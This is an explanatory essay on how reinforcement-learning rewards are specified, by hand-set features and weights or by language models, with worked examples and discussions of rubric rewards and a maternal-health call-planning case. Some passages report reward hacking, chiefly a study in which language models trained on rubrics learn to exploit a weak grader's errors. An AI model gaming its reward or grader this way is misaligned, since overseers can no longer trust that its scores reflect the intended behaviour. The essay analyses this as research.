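# Reward specification by natural language and by hand-designed features: who sets the objective and how it can be audited

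## Rewards, features and weights

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Reward specification means writing that rule so that the behaviour that scores best is also the behaviour somebody wanted. Engineers have usually done this by hand, choosing features (quantities to measure) and weights (how much each feature counts). A person can now instead type an instruction in ordinary words, and a language model turns it into the weights or into code for the whole function. Either way, the agent receives only the numbers, not the intention behind them, so it matters a good deal who chose the reward function and whether anyone else can check it.

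### Three agents and three landmarks

Simple Spread, a simulated game that researchers use to test teams of agents, has all the relevant parts and is small enough to work through by hand. Three agents and three landmarks start at random places in a square two units wide, and the agents have to cover all the landmarks without colliding. The game comes from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), and the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* documents the current version. A run lasts 25 steps, and at each step an agent can stay put or push left, right, down or up. A landmark counts as covered when an agent is within 0.1 of it, and two agents collide when their centres are less than 0.3 apart.

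The state is where everything is and how fast it is moving at one moment. An action is one agent's choice of move. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action from what it observes, and training adjusts that rule. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The reward function assigns a number to each step of a trajectory. The return is the discounted sum of those numbers, in which the reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

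The discount factor γ is part of the specification because it affects which routes an agent prefers. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every route that reaches the goal has the same value, however long it is. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route has the highest value, which is usually what the designer wants.

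A reward function and a discount factor together rank trajectories by return. When outcomes are uncertain, they rank policies by average return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A driver who completes nine trips in ten safely and crashes on the tenth averages 4, and so ranks above the parked car. Few people would agree with that ordering. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for parking to rank higher, which is not obvious from the three numbers because each looks sensible on its own.

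### The reward as a weighted sum

A common way to write a reward is to add up several measurements, each multiplied by a number:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a quantity that the program can measure, such as a distance or a speed. Each w is a weight, and the list of weights is the weight vector. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) use this form for a racing game in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*. They point out that the features determine what the reward measures, and the weights determine how strongly it enforces each feature.

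Simple Spread fits the form with two features. The first, f₁, is minus the total distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, and the second, f₂, is minus the number of pairs of agents in collision. Both have a maximum of zero. The example here compares two short runs, with invented numbers and far coarser steps than the real game has. In the direct run, the agents head straight for their landmarks and two of them collide on the way. In the cautious run, one agent waits to let another pass.

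| Step | Direct run: distance left | Direct run: collisions | Cautious run: distance left | Cautious run: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the direct run's discounted distance feature totals −(1.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0) = −1.74, and its one collision, which happens one step into the run, contributes −0.9. The cautious run totals −2.42 for distance and zero for collisions. With weights of 5 for distance and 2 for collisions, the direct run returns −10.5 and the cautious run −12.1, so the direct run is better. Changing only the weights, to 2 for distance and 5 for collisions, gives returns of −8.0 and −4.8, so the cautious run is better.

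The ratio between two weights shows how the reward trades one feature against the other. Under (5, 2), one collision counts as much as 0.4 units of distance for one step. Under (2, 5), it counts as much as 2.5 units, more than the width of the square. The ranking of these two runs flips when the collision weight passes 0.76 of the distance weight, though a longer detour would have changed that threshold. The discount factor can also change the ranking. With weights of (5, 3), the direct run wins if γ is above one half and loses if it is below, because the collision comes early and part of the benefit comes late. To tell from the weights which behaviour will score best, a reader also needs to know γ and have some idea of which runs are possible.

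### Base reward and shaping

The base reward is the reward that defines the task. In the standard game it is dense, because the distance term changes with nearly every move and gives an agent some indication at each step of whether things are improving. A person asked to state the goal would more likely say "cover all three landmarks", and a reward written that way is sparse. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) uses a sparse version of *Simple Spread* in which the agents get +4 when they occupy all the landmarks, −1 when any of them collide, and nothing otherwise.

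The sparse rule is easier to state and harder to misread, but untrained agents move more or less at random and will hardly ever occupy all three landmarks at once. Almost every step gives zero reward, and the little feedback the agents get comes mainly from collisions, which teaches them to keep apart but not to cover the landmarks. The +4 reward is even rarer in a larger room. Muslimani and colleagues write that sparse rewards are used less in practice, despite their simplicity, because current algorithms have difficulty learning from infrequent signals.

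People add shaping terms, which are extra rewards for signs of progress on top of the base reward. Shaping can determine whether agents learn at all. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained three agents on a foraging game in which a piece of food yields a reward only if enough agents load it at once. Without shaping, the agents succeeded in 0.1% of test runs after 100,000 runs of training. With shaping, they succeeded in 94% or more. A language model set the shaping weights, but the researchers say that hand-set weights over the same features would plausibly have worked as well. They did not run that comparison. On Simple Spread, where agents already succeeded in 74.4% of runs with the dense base reward, the best shaped version reached 86.7%.

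A careless shaping term can replace the task it was supposed to help with. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it, back off and touch it again, instead of trying to win. There is a form of shaping that removes this particular temptation. Give every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, and pay only for the change in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

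Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding such a term does not change the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward may change it unless one assumes more about the environment.

In the running example, let Φ be minus the distance left. A team that cuts the distance from 1.0 to 0.4 earns 0.9 × (−0.4) + 1.0 = 0.64 for the step. If it then drifts back to 1.0, it earns −0.5, for a discounted total of 0.19 over the two steps. Standing still for both steps also earns 0.19, so the team gains nothing by going back and forth.

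A weight vector can appear in either the base reward or a potential. In the base reward, it determines which trajectory is best. In a potential of the form Φ = w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ, with fixed weights, it is supposed to change only how quickly the agents find the best trajectory. A list of weights can look the same in both cases, so readers first need to check where the weights are used.

### Learning together, and learning from old experience

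When there are several agents, their individual rewards can favor different outcomes, even in a cooperative game like this one. The Farama Foundation code gives every agent the same distance term but penalizes only the agents involved in a collision, with half the weight on each part by default. On the numbers above, the two agents that collided would each score −1.32 in the direct run and −1.21 in the cautious one, while the third would score −0.87 and −1.21. The direct run was therefore better by the third agent's reward but worse by the other two's. Cooperative learning in the strict sense avoids this conflict by giving the whole team one joint reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the field this way, and Keddouri and colleagues train their agents with such a reward. Each agent still acts on its own partial view, and because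 all of them are learning at once, an action that used to work may fail only because a teammate now behaves differently. The joint reward also gives little information about any one agent's contribution, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Lowe and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which N agents have two actions each and receive a reward only if all of them choose the same one. The probability that an update from a single try points in the right direction halves with every agent added.

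Many learning methods store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each entry records the situation, the action, the reward and what came next. Murphy gives two advantages: the program can learn from each step many times, and a random sample is less skewed than a series of consecutive steps. The buffer has a fixed size, so new entries replace old ones. In the work of Keddouri and colleagues, it held 5,000 runs, each stored with the reward calculated at the time. Those rewards remain correct as long as the reward function doesn't change. If someone changes the weights from (5, 2) to (2, 5) halfway through training, the second step of the direct run is still stored with a reward of −5.0, although it should be −6.2 under the new weights. The program keeps learning from the old figure until the entry is replaced. When Keddouri and colleagues let a language model reissue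 the weights before every run, success on Simple Spread fell to 15.2%. They attribute this partly to outdated rewards in the buffer, but changing the weights also removes the guarantee behind potential-based shaping and shifts the target faster than the agents can follow. The experiments do not show how much each contributed.

### Two ways to write the rule

In the older approach, an engineer chooses the features and weights, trains the agents, looks at what they do, and adjusts the reward. In the newer one, a person writes an instruction and a language model produces the features, the weights or both. Much of the published work lies between these extremes. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) lists three systems in which a language model writes the reward, two of which keep people involved. Text2Reward generates code from a plain-language goal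 with a person in the loop, and REvolve draws on human feedback. The third, Eureka, has the model revise its own reward code through an automatic search.

In Afonso and colleagues' study of a racing game, engineers wrote the reward features (speed, leaving the track, position on the road), and OpenAI's o3 model chose their weights from a stated goal. The model then revised the weights five times after reading statistics on how the trained car had driven. A human expert did the same job from the same written summaries, and neither saw the car drive. With the model's final weights, the car finished the lap in 80.4% of test runs. With the expert's best weights, it finished in 93.6%, but with the expert's next and final revision, it finished in 26.0%. The expert achieved the better result but was less consistent, though this was a single comparison on one track.

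Keddouri and colleagues split the job in much the same way for Simple Spread. People wrote five features (closeness to a landmark, coverage by the whole team, collisions, spacing and speed) and kept the game's own reward as the base. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, turned an instruction into five weights between 0 and 5 for use in a potential. In one of their experiments, "team coordination" had a weight of 5 on coverage and 2 on collisions, and "avoid collisions" had 2 and 5. The same two weight vectors reversed the order of the two runs in the worked example, where they were weights in the base reward, but in a fixed potential they should not change the best policy.

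## Who makes the choices inside a reward function

A person who types "avoid collisions" into the system that Keddouri and colleagues built has some influence on the reward but can hardly be said to set the objective. The game's own reward still defines the task, engineers wrote the five features, and a language model picked the numbers. In most recent systems, no single person or program makes all the decisions that set the objective.

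### Six choices

Somebody has to choose the base reward, the features, the weights, and the rule that combines the terms. The features matter because a reward cannot respond to a quantity that the program doesn't measure, whatever the instruction was. The combining rule matters too. In a weighted sum, a good score on one feature can make up for a bad score on another, but in a product, a single zero makes the whole product zero. When there are several candidate rewards, a person or a program has to pick one. Somebody also decides whether the reward may change, and if so, whether it may change between training runs or during one.

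An engineer who designs a reward function by hand makes all six choices. Newer systems leave some of them to a language model. The model may set the weights on fixed features, write the reward as code, grade behaviour against a written text, or propose several reward functions for a separate rule to choose from. The table shows who usually makes each choice.

| Choice | Hand design | Model fills in weights | Model writes code | Model grades against a text | Model proposes, rule selects |
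|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | Engineer | Engineer | Model, from a task description | Author of the text | Model, within an engineer's limits |
| Features | Engineer | Engineer | Model, from the simulator's variables | Author of the text | Model, from an engineer's list |
| Weights | Engineer | Model | Model | Engineer, author or grader | Model |
| Combination | Engineer | Engineer | Model | Engineer or grader | Model |
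| Choice among candidates | Engineer | None to make | Automatic search or a person | Usually none to make | Rule that the user picks |
| When it may change | Engineer | Engineer's schedule | Between training runs | Usually fixed before training | When the user gives a new instruction |

### Weights from an instruction

In Keddouri and colleagues' pipeline, engineers first write the five features, once for each game, and keep them within fixed bounds. The foraging game uses equivalents of the five Simple Spread features, such as closeness to food and readiness to load it together. An operator then types an instruction, such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage", and the language model returns one weight for each feature in a fixed format. A program builds the potential from these weights, and the agents train on the base reward plus the shaping term derived from that potential.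 The language model stays frozen throughout and receives nothing that the agents learn.

The limit of 0 to 5 on each weight settles some things that an operator might have wanted to decide. Together with the bounds on the features, it keeps the shaping term to about 5% of the size of the base reward, so no instruction can make the guidance outweigh the task. It also rules out negative weights. The speed feature measures how fast the agents move, so the strongest possible response to "go slowly" is a weight of 0, which only removes speed from the shaping term. An instruction to keep one agent in reserve doesn't correspond to any feature, but the model still has to return five numbers.

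The engineers also decide how quickly a new instruction takes effect. One of their schedules freezes the weights for a whole phase of training, and another blends each new weight vector with the old one, giving the new one a share of 0.2. Suppose that coverage and collisions have weights of (5, 2) and a new instruction makes the model return (2, 5) from then on. Under the second schedule, the weights are (4.4, 2.6) after the next run, and collisions outweigh coverage only after four runs.

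The operator chooses only how much to emphasize each of five features that engineers had already selected. If the potential is fixed, this emphasis should not change the best policy. The base reward, which the operator does not change, sets the trade-off between covering the landmarks quickly and avoiding collisions. Keddouri and colleagues nevertheless describe each weight as how much the operator currently cares about a feature. An operator who took this literally might wrongly expect "avoid collisions" to produce a team that covers the landmarks more slowly but collides less.

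### Rewards written as code

Keddouri and colleagues chose this narrow interface deliberately. They point out that a language model that writes code can express far more, but the code is harder to audit and may add terms that void the guarantee behind potential-based shaping.

Eureka and Text2Reward, both presented in 2024, are the best-known systems in which a language model writes the reward function. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) summarizes their results. Eureka gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and GPT-4 wrote a reward program. After seeing the training results, GPT-4 could change the program's constants, the form of its equations or its components. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human practitioners on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. Text2Reward, which relied on human feedback for revisions, reached success rates above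 94% on new locomotion tasks.

The model in these systems chose both the features and the weights, and it could replace the weighted sum with any other formula. People still decided which variables the simulator exposed, how to word the task, and how an automatic search would judge one candidate better than another. That last decision is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the reward function, but it determines which reward function the search selects.

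### Rewards from a written standard

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes models that write reward code from models that assign reward values directly. Reward code is fixed text, so anyone who wants to check a reward later can run the code on the same trajectory and get the same number. When a model assigns the values directly, the model's judgement is part of the reward function.

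*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. A user described the desired behaviour once, before training. GPT-3 then received a prompt containing the task, the user's description, an account of what the agent had done, and a question about whether this met the user's objective. Its answer became the reward, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Users could give examples, such as ten ways of splitting a sum of money, each with a note on whether the agent's response was acceptable, or they could name a principle. In simple two-player games, the researchers tried total welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness (the best result for the worse-off player) and Pareto-optimality (nobody can gain without somebody else losing).

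The user did not have to supply a feature or a weight for any of this. But engineers wrote the program that turned each outcome into words, and GPT-3 could not grade anything the program left out. The researchers also adjusted the wording of the question on one game until the answers were accurate, then kept that wording for the other games.

Rubric-based rewards, which became common in 2025 and 2026, break the written standard into a checklist. The agent is usually a language model that writes an answer and receives the reward at the end. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort rewards for training language models into those learned from people's preferences, those that apply a rule, such as checking the answer against a known solution, and those that use a language model as judge. Rubrics are mainly for questions that no simple rule can check,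 such as medical advice, though the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that they also help alongside such rules.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. The writing model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then assigned numbers to the labels by hand: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another model judged whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share that it met:

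r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Take a rubric with one essential item (weight 1.0), one important item (0.7) and one optional item (0.3). An answer that meets only the essential item scores one half, and so does an answer that meets only the other two. The model that labeled the items did not choose these weights, and the formula lets the other items make up for a missing essential one, which contradicts the ordinary meaning of "essential".

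There are other ways to combine the items. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, includes strict criteria, and an answer that violates one gets a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric. Its developers set the weights between parts by trying different settings and comparing the results (an ablation study), so their choice of test helped determine the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but nobody can say exactly how much any one item counted.

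Who writes the criteria varies just as much. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), subject experts grade a batch of examples once. The researchers turn those grades into named, weighted criteria and train on the rubric only after checking that it ranks examples as the experts did. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses several language models to propose criteria and a further stage to merge them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge on pairs of answers with the better one marked, so the standard ultimately comes from whoever marked the pairs.

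Who writes the rubric may matter less than what information the writer has. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics on HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written grading criteria. Training on human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, and training on model-written ones gave 35.9%. When the model wrote its rubrics without a reference answer, the score dropped to 32.0%.

The grader also decides what each criterion means in practice, and a model trained against it tends to learn to exploit its errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science rubrics with a weak or a strong grader, and had a panel of three stronger models check the grading. At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader,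 that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

However, a stronger grader could not make up for a rubric that left things out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model after training, but judges who compared the answers without it preferred the earlier version. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because the rubrics mostly reward the presence of particular content, which longer answers are more likely to contain.

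### The case for replacing numbers with language

Su and colleagues go further than any of these systems. Writing in January 2026, they argue that hand-set rewards for teams of agents are becoming obsolete and that people should state objectives in ordinary language instead. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Turning an intention into numbers loses part of it.
2. A sentence keeps what the numbers lose, because a language model knows what people usually mean by it.
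3. Language models already write rewards as well as experts do.
4. The same sentence works in new settings, where the old weights would not.
5. A model can revise the reward when agents misbehave, without waiting for an engineer.

They also think people can review a sentence more easily than a list of weights, which is a separate, testable claim about readers.

It is hard to dispute that numbers lose something. Su and colleagues' example is "collaborate efficiently", by which people mean little duplicated work, a sensible division of tasks, smooth handovers and recovery when something goes wrong. A sum with one term for finishing the task and another for collisions misses most of this. But in the system they propose, the agents still learn from numbers. Su and colleagues ask whether it might be possible to "bypass this translation entirely", and a few lines later they explain that the language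 model "translates these descriptions into executable reward code". So the translation is still there, and part of the intention can still get lost in it. A model now does the work instead of an engineer. (They also discuss agents that are themselves language models and coordinate by talking, but they rightly treat this as a different idea.)

An instruction can preserve a person's intention only if it expresses that intention. Su and colleagues concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. They add that different language models, or the same model with different prompts, may write substantially different rewards from identical words. This ambiguity is a more serious problem than they acknowledge. They suggest it could be useful because it produces a wider variety of rewards to explore. That would help if a later test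 could pick out the right reward, but the test would need to include the intention that the sentence left out. Someone who meant "help each other" gains nothing from a reward that trains agents to keep apart very well. A more capable model would write better code for whichever reading it chose, but to find the intended one, it would have to ask the person or have information about them that the sentence doesn't contain.

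There is evidence that models can match experts, but most of it comes from other settings. Eureka and similar systems mainly dealt with single agents, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, so they provide little evidence about credit assignment, one of Su and colleagues' main complaints about hand-set rewards. Su and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason through rewards for verifiably correct answers, as a sign that language-based training has become mainstream. Yang and colleagues, however, classify its reward as rule-based, along with others that rely on manually designed or naturally available checks. By that classification, DeepSeek-R1 is a success for a hand-specified reward with one very simple feature.

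The claim about new settings has a similar problem. As Su and colleagues say, "Minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" applies equally well to 2 robots or 20, in a warehouse or a hospital. It applies so widely because it leaves out how much throughput one collision is worth. The weights supply that value, and in the worked example with the three landmarks, it decided which run was better. A hospital would presumably want a different value from a warehouse, and the instruction provides neither. The same problem arises in Su and colleagues' own test of changing objectives. The new instruction is that "safety is now paramount", and they translate it into a reward of 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. Some people would read "paramount" as ruling out any trade against speed, while others might be happy with 0.7. The instruction didn't determine the weights, so the researchers had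 to choose them.

Su and colleagues accept that revising rewards frequently during training may destabilize learning. The collapse that Keddouri and colleagues saw when a model reissued the weights before every run supports this for at least one game. In CARD, the system that Su and colleagues follow here, a language model judges whether the agents' behaviour matches the stated objective, and the reward changes without human intervention. If the language model has misread the instruction, it may well judge the behaviour by the same misreading. Su and colleagues recommend human approval of changes where safety is critical, which seems right, but it gives up much of the speed that was supposed to be the advantage.

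The paper contains no experiments of its own, but it proposes five with falsifiable hypotheses. It predicts that in the near future, language models will draft rewards for engineers to refine, which is a much weaker and more plausible claim than the one in its title. Describing a goal in words clearly helps people who know what they want but can't write reward code. However, somebody still has to decide whatever the description leaves open.

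### Low-income and older mothers

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends mothers weekly automated voice messages with health information. Health workers also phone a limited number of them each week to encourage them to keep listening. Suppose a health worker tells the planning software to "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses this instruction to show what can go wrong when a language model writes a reward that affects many people at once.

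They treat the planning problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each beneficiary is in one of two states, high or low engagement, and may move between them every week whether or not anybody calls. The default reward is 1 for each week a beneficiary spends in the high state. The software estimates how much reward a call to each beneficiary would add, and the health workers call those with the highest estimates. Unlike the agents in Simple Spread, the beneficiaries don't learn from the reward. Only the planner uses it, to determine who gets a call.

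The word "and" is already ambiguous. Let s be 1 when a beneficiary is engaged, L be 1 when she has a low income, and O be 1 when she is older. Both of these rewards are possible readings of the instruction:

R = s × L × O

R = s × L + s × O

The product counts only women who are both poor and older, so the planner has no reason to call a poor woman of 22. The sum counts women in either group, and counts those in both groups twice. Verma and colleagues present such a pair of formulas as two legitimate options. Yet their language model prompt for the ARMMAN data includes a sample answer for "older and rich" that rewards only people who are both, and a health worker would never see that sample.

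The two groups would compete for the same calls even if everybody agreed on the formula. Verma and colleagues' solution is the Social Choice Language Model, in which a language model proposes rewards but does not make the final selection.

First, the generator gives the language model a description of the problem, a list of features and the instruction, and the model writes four one-line reward functions in Python. The software simulates each one and reports how engagement would be spread across the age, income and education brackets. The model picks the best of the four as a starting point for the next round. After five rounds there are 20 candidates. Simulating them makes sense because, as *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) points out for this kind of problem, people judge a proposed reward by the policy it leads to and not in isolation.

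Next, the scorer rates every candidate separately on each part of the instruction. In the main version, a language model writes a reward for "prioritize low-income beneficiaries" alone, and the score is how much of that reward the candidate's calling plan would earn, compared with the default plan. The scorer then does the same for older beneficiaries. In a version that needs less computation, the language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5.

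The user chooses a welfare function, which then combines the scores and selects the winner. The utilitarian function selects the candidate with the highest sum, the Nash function the one with the highest product, and the egalitarian function the one whose lowest score is highest. Each function selects a different reward with the invented scores below, where 1.0 means no change from the default plan.

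| Candidate | Low-income score | Older score | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2.90 (wins) | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.30 | 2.80 | 1.95 (wins) | 1.30 |
| C | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.35 (wins) |

Candidate A helps low-income women a great deal but does nothing for older women. Candidate C helps both groups equally, but its total is lower. A health worker could reasonably prefer either, and the original sentence doesn't specify which to choose.

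Verma and colleagues tested the system in simulations with 2,100 beneficiaries and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The beneficiaries' characteristics, and their behaviour when nobody called, came from ARMMAN's data. The effects of the calls were synthetic because the programme had made too few calls to estimate them well. The researchers tested 12 two-part instructions, such as "high age and low income", each on 15 versions of the problem. The language model was Gemini Pro, for which the paper cites Google's 2023 report, so the results come from a model about three years old. A current model would probably write better candidate reward functions, but the instructions would be just as ambiguous.

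The comparison is with the Decision-Language Model, an earlier system in which the language model also makes the final selection. The table shows the percentage change in engagement, relative to the default plan, for the two groups named in each instruction. Since "low" and "high" have no fixed meaning, the researchers measured the result for the most extreme bracket of each feature and then for the three most extreme.

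| Who or what selects | Sum of both changes, one bracket | Smaller change, one bracket | Sum of both changes, three brackets | Smaller change, three brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.2 | −5.3 | −8.7 | −7.7 |
| Highest sum | 21.5 | 2.2 | −3.4 | −4.4 |
| Highest product | 20.6 | 2.1 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| Highest minimum | 11.5 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

On the narrow reading, the separate rule did much better than the language model's own selection, whichever welfare function it used. The size of the gain depended heavily on the quality of the scores. When the language model rated the candidates from 1 to 5, the gain under the sum rule fell from 21.5% to 8.7%, and the less favoured group lost 6.5%. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is within about 10% of its true value, the selected reward achieves at least 81% of the best available welfare. The proof covers errors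 in measuring a score, but not scores that measure the wrong thing.

A user would choose the egalitarian rule to protect the worse-off group, but on the narrow reading this group did no better than under the sum rule (2.1% against 2.2%), and the total gain was about half as large. Verma and colleagues report that the egalitarian rule made more balanced selections in individual cases. On the broader readings it did protect the worse-off group better, but most of the gains had disappeared.

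Those broader readings deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Verma and colleagues describe the trends as very similar, and the separate rule still beats the language model. But with three brackets, the groups named in the instructions ended up worse off than if nobody had given an instruction. The brackets are also odd for this purpose. The age brackets run from 10–20 to 51–60, so on the narrow reading, "older" beneficiaries of a maternal-health programme are women in their fifties, which is unlikely to be what a health worker who used the phrase had in mind. In a sample simulation printed in the appendix, this bracket accounts for about 1% of all engagement, and the lowest income bracket for about 15%. The headline figure adds the two percentage changes, so a few calls to a very small group can raise it as much as many calls to a large one.

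A new reward can also shift calls among people whom the instruction never mentioned. In one simulation, an instruction to prioritize low-income beneficiaries reduced engagement among highly educated women. The Social Choice Language Model lets a user add an objective for each unmentioned feature to keep its distribution unchanged. Verma and colleagues measured the shift by how much engagement would have to move between brackets to restore the original pattern. Across 18 instructions, including six with only one part, the extra objectives cut the average shift from 0.316 to 0.099, while the gain for the intended groups rose slightly, from 13.1% to 15.4%. Adding the same request to the Decision-Language Model's prompt reduced the shift only from 0.302 to 0.276 and eliminated the 6.8% gain. This is good evidence for scoring side effects explicitly instead of only mentioning them in the prompt.

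By choosing the welfare function, the user decides how to trade off one named group against another. The user could also give the parts of the instruction different weights. But the user does not decide who counts as low-income or older. In the tests with made-up features, the researchers prompted the language model to decide for itself whether "low" meant the lowest bracket or the lowest three, and they made their own choice separately when they measured the results. The user does not choose the features either. Verma and colleagues motivate their example with older women who have trouble getting to a clinic, but the data contain only age, income and education, so the planner can't identify those women.

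The rule can also select only from the candidates it is given. One sample in the appendix responds to "focus on the young mothers by age" with a reward for women who finished school between sixth and ninth grade. If all 20 candidates had a flaw like that, every welfare function would select a flawed reward. Because the new reward replaces the default one, it can also give some women no weight at all, as the product formula does. *VORTEX* (2025), which simulates 800 mothers in the same programme, avoids this by keeping a fixed base reward of 0.8 for an engaged mother and 0.2 for a disengaged one, and adding the language-guided part to it.

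Social choice theory normally concerns how to combine the preferences of different people. In this system, the "voters" are the parts of one person's instruction, so the part about low-income women counts as a voter even though the women themselves have no vote. Verma and colleagues say the system could easily take instructions from several users, which would let health workers who disagree each enter their own priorities. The women who receive the calls could in principle be among those users, although the experiments did not include them.

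## Where hand-designed rewards go wrong

To judge how well a language model translates an instruction into a reward, it is fairer to compare the result with the rewards engineers write than with a perfect reward, which would rank every behaviour exactly as the person would. Engineers' rewards are what the model would replace, and a perfect reward doesn't exist for most tasks. Engineers' rewards are also a lower standard than one might expect.

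*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 surveyed practitioners had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and the aim is for it to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. After it drinks, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A reward for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the true aim is a count of steps, the researchers could check how well any reward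 served it.

The researchers tried 5,196 rewards, each defined by four numbers. They trained ten agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. If some rewards were simply better than others, the two rankings would largely agree. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor γ, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The γ result is ambiguous because γ helps determine which behaviour is best, so a reward may do badly under a new γ because it now favours different behaviour. The learning-rate result is clearer evidence because the learning rate doesn't affect which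 behaviour is best.

Changing the whole algorithm gave similar results. Among 107 rewards that practitioners had written, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across pairs of four algorithms. One reward did well with DDQN but very badly with A2C. In 30 further training runs with each algorithm, agents averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, out of a possible million. A researcher who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several will therefore tend to favour the algorithm used for tuning. Comparisons between an engineer's reward and a language model's have the same problem, because which reward does better might depend on the algorithm.

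Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people from four American research universities design rewards for the game. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Booth and colleagues call them all experts, though taking a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

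Twenty-five of the 30 submitted a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that also worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 of the 30, or 53%, submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task, even though the grid had at most 36 squares. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, so poor training can't explain the failures.

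They also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards, meaning that an earlier attempt had been clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 runs. That is only four steps in a run of 200, so the 68% may include some mild cases. In one of the more serious cases, a participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

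### Good moments and good totals

Almost all the participants added some shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger. The shaping often went wrong in the same way. Twenty-five of the 30 chose their numbers by asking how good each state was in itself. One reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. This led to the following reward:

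| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

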